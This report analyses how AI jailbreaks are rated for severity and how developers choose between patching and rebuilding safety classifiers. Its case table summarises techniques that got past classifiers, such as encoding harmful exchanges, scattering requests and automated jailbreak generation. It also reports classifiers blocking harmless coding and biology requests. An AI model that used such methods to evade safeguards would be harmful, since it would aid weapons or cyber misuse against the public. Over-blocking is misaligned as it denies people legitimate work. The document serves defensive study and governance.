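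CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a rival scale for the US government that covers part of this gap. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the method). Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agentic work within days, which would have moved it from the bottom to the top of the depth axis. Anthropic's draft and the Forum's scale don't score depth separately, although a jailbreak that works in agentic tasks would probably score higher on ease of weaponization or deployment.

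### No agreed scale for biology

Neither of the industry's two scales covers biological weapons. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed biosafety thresholds and ways of reporting biological evaluations, but no jailbreak scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the work extended to other catastrophic risks and suggest building on existing standards such as SecureBio's BioTIER. CNAS's axes could apply to any subject. JEF includes tests on chemical and biological weapons, and 0DIN later added seven scoring attributes for kinds of harm JEF had not covered. However, JEF doesn't measure capability gain or whether a person could carry out the instructions.

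The cybersecurity scales would need substantial changes to work for jailbreaks of weapons safeguards. Anthropic's capability gain axis measures whether the output helps experts and not only novices, but the company's weapons safeguards exist largely because a model might help novices. A jailbreak that gave a novice a complete and correct plan could score low on that axis if an expert already knew everything in the plan.

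Measuring how much a jailbreak helps an attacker is also harder in biology than in cybersecurity. A grader can run an exploit on a test computer within minutes, but can't safely make a pathogen to check whether the instructions work. The alternative is a controlled trial like Anthropic's, which is slow and, with 24 people, too small to detect modest effects. Attackers could also use a detailed published rubric to learn what makes an answer useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics precise enough for a specialist to apply. In biology, that may mean publishing the criteria and giving the specific answers only to approved graders.

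### From a score to a response

Anthropic presents its severity levels mainly as a common language for developers and governments. Under the Forum's scale, a jailbreak that gives no capability gain goes to the ordinary policy process, and organisations can use the other ratings to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. 0DIN has the most definite thresholds, but they determine which reports qualify for a bounty. A report qualifies if the answers reach 70% on the relevant test, or 80% for copied text.

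CNAS lists responses from weakest to strongest, starting with a patch, then broader corrections to the safeguards, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and finally ending public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the jailbreak still worked. CNAS wants stronger and faster responses to higher risks but doesn't specify which ratings would justify which step.

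Setting fixed responses in advance would make governments more predictable, but every disputed point on an axis would matter more. Resilient Cyber reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recently moved US civilian agencies away from this approach for software flaws, replacing repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision process that considers more than severity. A similar process for jailbreaks could prioritize a moderate jailbreak that criminals are already using over a more severe one that only a government tester has found.

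## When to patch and when to rebuild

A developer can use a severity score to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, but the choice between patching and rebuilding depends mostly on why the safeguards failed. In 2025 and 2026, developers patched their safeguards after some universal jailbreaks and rebuilt them after others. The most drastic response, taking a model offline, came after a narrow jailbreak rather than a universal one.

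### The cases compared

| Case | What was found | Breadth | Cause | Response | Cost of the response | Outside check of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first-generation classifiers | Attacks that scattered the request or disguised the answer | Not tied to one weapons topic | Each classifier saw only half of the exchange | Rebuild: exchange classifier, later with a probe | 50% more compute at first, about 96% less in the final version | Government institutes attacked versions of it, but the published figures are Anthropic's |
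| Government tests of Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | A way of encoding harmful exchanges | Universal | Standard detection missed the encoding | Rebuild of the architecture | Not published | No published retest |
| Automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers | A procedure that generates new jailbreaks | Universal within biology | Weaknesses common to trained classifiers, and cheap repeated attempts | Measures that neither company has described | Not published | The AI Security Institute is helping to test them, with no results yet |
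| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen reported weaknesses | Some universal | Gaps in training and wrong settings | Mostly patches | Not published | The institute attacked repaired versions |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing | Universal | Not published | Patches, alongside new activation classifiers | More blocks, some of them on harmless work | FAR.AI later found none, using fixed techniques |
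| Claude Fable 5 | A way to get flaws identified and one exploit written | Narrow | Repairing code and attacking it overlap | Suspension, then a patch | Nearly three weeks offline and more false positives in coding | CAISI tested it, but accounts of its verdict differ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | Combinations of mostly public techniques | Universal within a field | Known techniques still worked together | None announced | None known | Not applicable |

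The cause of a jailbreak explains how the developers responded better than its breadth does. Anthropic rebuilt its first classifiers because each saw only half of the exchange, which retraining couldn't change, while OpenAI could correct most of the faults in GPT-5's safeguards within the existing design.

Outsiders can compare the drawbacks and benefits of the response to a jailbreak only for the exchange classifier. GPT-5 had the best outside check, because the testers attacked the repaired safeguards and could look for ways around each fix. The published figure for Fable 5's patch, by contrast, covers only the reported technique.

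### The case for patching

A patch can be ready within days. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that new defences kept failing within hours of release, and proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each family after seeing a few examples. This was a fairly new argument in AI safety at the time, when most researchers were still looking for a defence that would withstand every attack.

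To test patching, researchers ran six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each guarded by an input classifier. They took one successful example of each kind, had another model write up to 1,000 variations of each, and retrained the classifier on the results together with harmless requests. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold for altered versions the classifier had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. Much of the improvement came from the variations, since attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average after retraining on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% with all the variations.

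Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues measured them on general chatbot conversations, not on the biology and security questions where false positives tend to concentrate. They also prepared the altered attacks in advance, and nobody tried to defeat the retrained classifier using knowledge of how it had been trained. They acknowledge that an attacker might do this.

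Anthropic normally patches its classifiers the same way, by retraining them on generated variations. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes an attempt to automate more of the process, using a classifier that picks out unfamiliar-looking requests and learns from them. In its tests, an existing guard model stopped as few as 12% of attacks when it hadn't been trained on that kind, while the adaptive one learned to stop them all within a median of two updates.

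*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the security company Sangfor uses to update a small classifier it sells to businesses. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training examples, roughly half of them harmless, and the system retrains the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

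These are the company's own figures, and the threats included gambling and misinformation, which are much less dangerous than weapons. The system also handles only single exchanges, not long conversations. But it did reasonably well on recreated versions of three jailbreak methods published outside the company. The final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 100 is perfect.

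Patches are also easy to undo. Sangfor trains each version from the same starting model, so it can discard a bad update and return to the previous version. A developer that replaces the whole design loses this advantage, and its earlier tests become much less useful.

### "Penetrate and patch"

In software security, "penetrate and patch" is a disparaging name for waiting until someone breaks into a product and then fixing the hole they used. Critics objected that this deals only with the holes people report and leaves developers reacting to attackers. A hurried patch can introduce new flaws, and many customers never install it. The critics wanted developers to design out whole classes of flaws, for instance by using programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

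The objection about pace applies to classifiers too, since the attacker chooses the next variation. Some of the others don't. A developer runs its classifiers on its own servers, so every user gets a patch at once. Attackers can't take the patch apart to see what it fixed, as they often do with software updates. (Neither advantage applies to models with public weights.)

In other ways patching works less well for AI than for software. A developer can only estimate how often a patched classifier still fails, and a classifier patch is more likely than a software patch to stop honest customers from using the product.

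The comparison with software is least useful for judging rebuilds. A memory-safe language prevents certain errors entirely, but no known classifier design prevents all jailbreaks, and the theorems on filtering give reason to doubt that a stand-alone filter could. Rebuilding makes jailbreaks rarer or harder to find but doesn't eliminate them, so the developer still has to patch afterwards.

### Counting days of exposure

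Suppose people find 12 variants of a jailbreak each year, and each works for five days before the developer patches it. If those periods never overlap, attackers have a working jailbreak on 60 days of the year. That is about one day in six, close to the upper limit Anthropic predicted for its own system.

Now suppose the developer can rebuild the safeguards in 90 days, which would cut the number of variants to two a year. While it rebuilds, it keeps patching, and about three variants appear (12 × 90/365), giving 15 days of exposure. In the remaining 275 days, about 1.5 more appear (2 × 275/365), adding 7.5 days. Total exposure is about 22 days in the first year and ten days in each later year.

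The table shows how the first-year result changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Patching only | With a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 22 days |
| Each variant works for only one day | 12 days | 4 days |
| The rebuild cuts variants only to ten a year | 60 days | 52 days |
| Each variant works for 20 days during the rebuild | 60 days | 67 days |
| One known jailbreak stays open throughout the rebuild | 60 days | 98 days |

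The answer reverses in the last two rows, where the rebuild interferes with patching. Patches may slow down if the same engineers do both jobs, and the rebuild loses its first-year advantage once each variant stays open for about 18 days. A developer might also decide not to patch a known jailbreak because the new design should block it, which would be worse.

Fast patching makes a rebuild less worthwhile. If each variant works for only one day, the rebuild saves about eight days of exposure in the first year, which may not justify the effort. A rebuild can also be finished too late to protect the model it was meant for. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 12 weeks, slightly less than the 90 days in the example. The rebuild is still worthwhile if the developer can use the new safeguards on the next model.

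Counting days treats every day as equally dangerous, but a day when a universal jailbreak for expert hacking works is far worse than a day when a trick for scanning public systems works. The number of variants that will work after a rebuild is also a guess until someone has attacked the new design.

### Five signs that a rebuild is due

Developers can't know in advance how many jailbreaks a rebuild would prevent, so they have to rely on indirect signs, some more reliable than others. They might consider rebuilding if variants of a jailbreak return after each fix, the safeguards lack necessary information, every patch adds false positives, a universal jailbreak greatly increases what attackers can do, or attackers can easily search for new jailbreaks.

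Returning variants are good evidence that patching is failing only if the developer accounts for the effort that went into finding them. Government testers kept breaking GPT-5.6, sometimes within hours, but needed increasingly sophisticated techniques for GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5's patches were helping. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer measure this by editing a known jailbreak into several versions and giving each to a different red-teamer, to see how much they can get from the model before patching stops them.

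Missing information is a stronger sign that a safeguard needs rebuilding. If a person given only the classifier's input couldn't tell harmful content from harmless content, more training won't help.

The patching process can also have blind spots. AdaptiveGuard learns only from requests that look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, its detector never triggered, so AdaptiveGuard never adapted. Sangfor's system failed against only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write its examples are weak in such languages. After two failed attempts, the system passed the problem to staff, which is a sensible limit on automatic patching.

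Rising false positives are less conclusive. Patches increased them for Anthropic's weapons classifiers and for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, but retraining can also reduce them. In a test of role-play prompts, Sangfor's classifier blocked 67% of harmless requests before its updates and 1.7% afterwards, while still catching about the same share of harmful ones.

Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier with advice from experts, described the permitted uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. It doesn't report how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so part of the reduction could have come from weaker protection. Even so, a developer should try better rules and more examples of harmless requests before concluding that the design is at fault.

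A universal jailbreak with a large capability gain calls for a fast response, but not necessarily a rebuild. If the cause is a wrong setting, the developer can correct it the same day, whereas a design fault may justify a rebuild even when the first jailbreak to reveal it was narrow, because someone may later find a broader one. Severity matters more for deciding how much to spend on a rebuild, because preventing a day of exposure is more valuable when the jailbreak is severe.

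Patching can be almost useless when attackers can find new jailbreaks with little effort. Suppose an attacker needs two days to find a new jailbreak and the developer needs five to block it. A jailbreak then works on five days in every seven, or about 260 days a year, however many patches the developer makes. The AI Security Institute's automated attack showed that finding jailbreaks can take little effort, and batch-level monitoring is a way to make it harder again.

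Missing information can justify a rebuild on its own, and so can searches that take little effort, because patches address neither problem. The other three signs are reasons to investigate the cause.

### While the rebuild is under way

A developer that decides to rebuild still has to protect the model during the weeks or months the rebuild takes. It can patch each new variant of the jailbreak, even if it expects to discard the patches later, and accept more false positives than it would in a permanent fix.

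A developer can also block a whole subject temporarily. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model while it worked on a more precise classifier. It introduced that classifier about two months later. Anthropic estimates that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. This was a precaution, not a response to a jailbreak, but the same measure would work after one. People with biology questions get weaker answers in the meantime, while everyone else can use the model normally.

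If a crude block isn't enough, the developer can limit the risky functions to users it knows, or suspend the model. It can restrict access quickly only if it already has a way to identify users. Anthropic had no reliable way to do so in June 2026, and had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

Anthropic has since promised to start temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise such responses before release.

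### Verified access for professionals

A filter can't distinguish a security team from a criminal who sends the same request, but an identity check sometimes can. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a new model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5.1, still sends requests for exploits or penetration testing to weaker models. Anthropic is opening the other version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted professionals through separate programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Members of the life sciences programme get safeguards suited to professional research, while restrictions in other fields stay in place.

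Anthropic also loosened the safeguards on the public version. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's earlier cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from the looser rules rather than a more accurate classifier.

The change carries some risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that nearly every company treats the discovery of previously unknown exploits as a major danger threshold. Anthropic and outside organisations tested the new cyber safeguards and found no critical-severity jailbreak, but less severe ones may exist.

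It is too early to judge how well verified access works. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. The announcement contains no figures on misuse by vetted users. Attackers have already used stolen access keys against other Anthropic customers, and a key to a model with fewer safeguards would be worth more to them. Small organisations may also struggle to qualify, as Moussouris warned about Mythos 5.

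### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a jailbreak reveals less. The developer can remove the material from the training data, or use unlearning, which means training the finished model to forget it.

In 2025, Clymer and colleagues called the effectiveness of removing data an open question, and reported that others had found ways around existing unlearning methods. The main difficulty is again dual use. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A model that knew nothing about growing the pathogen would be little use to them. The overlap between legitimate and harmful uses is even greater in cybersecurity.

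Removing data is also too slow to fix a model that is already in use, because the developer would have to train a new one. It is better suited to future models and to subjects with few harmless uses. Unlike verified access, it also takes the knowledge away from professionals, unless the developer trains a separate model for them.

### How long a repair can safely take

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system keeps risk below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues sketch one for a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and they tie the acceptable risk to how long a repair takes.

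The developer starts by measuring how long red-teamers need to get past the safeguards for a representative set of harmful requests. Suppose an attacker's project needs *r* answers, and the attacker would ask an unguarded model for *Q* answers a day. If getting past the safeguards for all *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days, the project takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days instead of *r*/*Q*. For example, a project that needs 100 answers at five a day takes 20 days without safeguards. If the safeguards add 40 days, it takes 60, and more attackers give up before finishing.

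Expert estimates turn these delays into an expected yearly harm:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* days of work, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the model didn't exist. The remainder is the model's contribution, which has to stay below the chosen threshold.

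A universal jailbreak removes the 40-day delay, but attackers still need time to finish their projects, so the risk rises gradually. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards using example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. A developer that always fixes the problem within a month of noticing it would therefore stay below the threshold if it noticed soon enough. If it couldn't repair the safeguards in that time, it would have to restrict access.

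By this reasoning, a 90-day rebuild would take the whole three months even if the developer learned of the jailbreak on the first day. The developer could rebuild safely only if it had a working patch or tightened access in the meantime.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the one-month limit is arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if someone publishes it. The argument doesn't hold for harms that happen within days. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can do great damage. To prevent harm from a working exploit, the developer has to rely more on blocking the first attempt and controlling access than on repairing the safeguards quickly.

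### Reports that arrive late or never

A developer can't start a repair until it learns about the jailbreak. If each report in the earlier example took 15 days to reach the right team, each variant would work for 20 days instead of five. Exposure would rise to 240 days a year with patching alone and to about 89 days in the first year with a rebuild.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. A user of Google's chatbot can mark an answer as unsafe, but can't describe the method that produced it and gets no acknowledgement. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience, reports often reached the right people only through personal contacts.

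Secrecy rules can also delay repairs at other companies. It is unclear whether the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties allow researchers to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The first company may patch its model while the same jailbreak keeps working elsewhere. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a jailbreak before the fix would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep the harmful details secret but let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their findings in general terms after the fix.

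They suspect that fear of lawsuits is another obstacle, since a record of a warning could later help prove negligence. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect.

As a longer-term solution, they point to the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. A similar body for AI could notify every affected developer at the same time and publish how long each took to fix the problem, a figure missing from most of the cases above. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process, though developers can still choose whether to respond.
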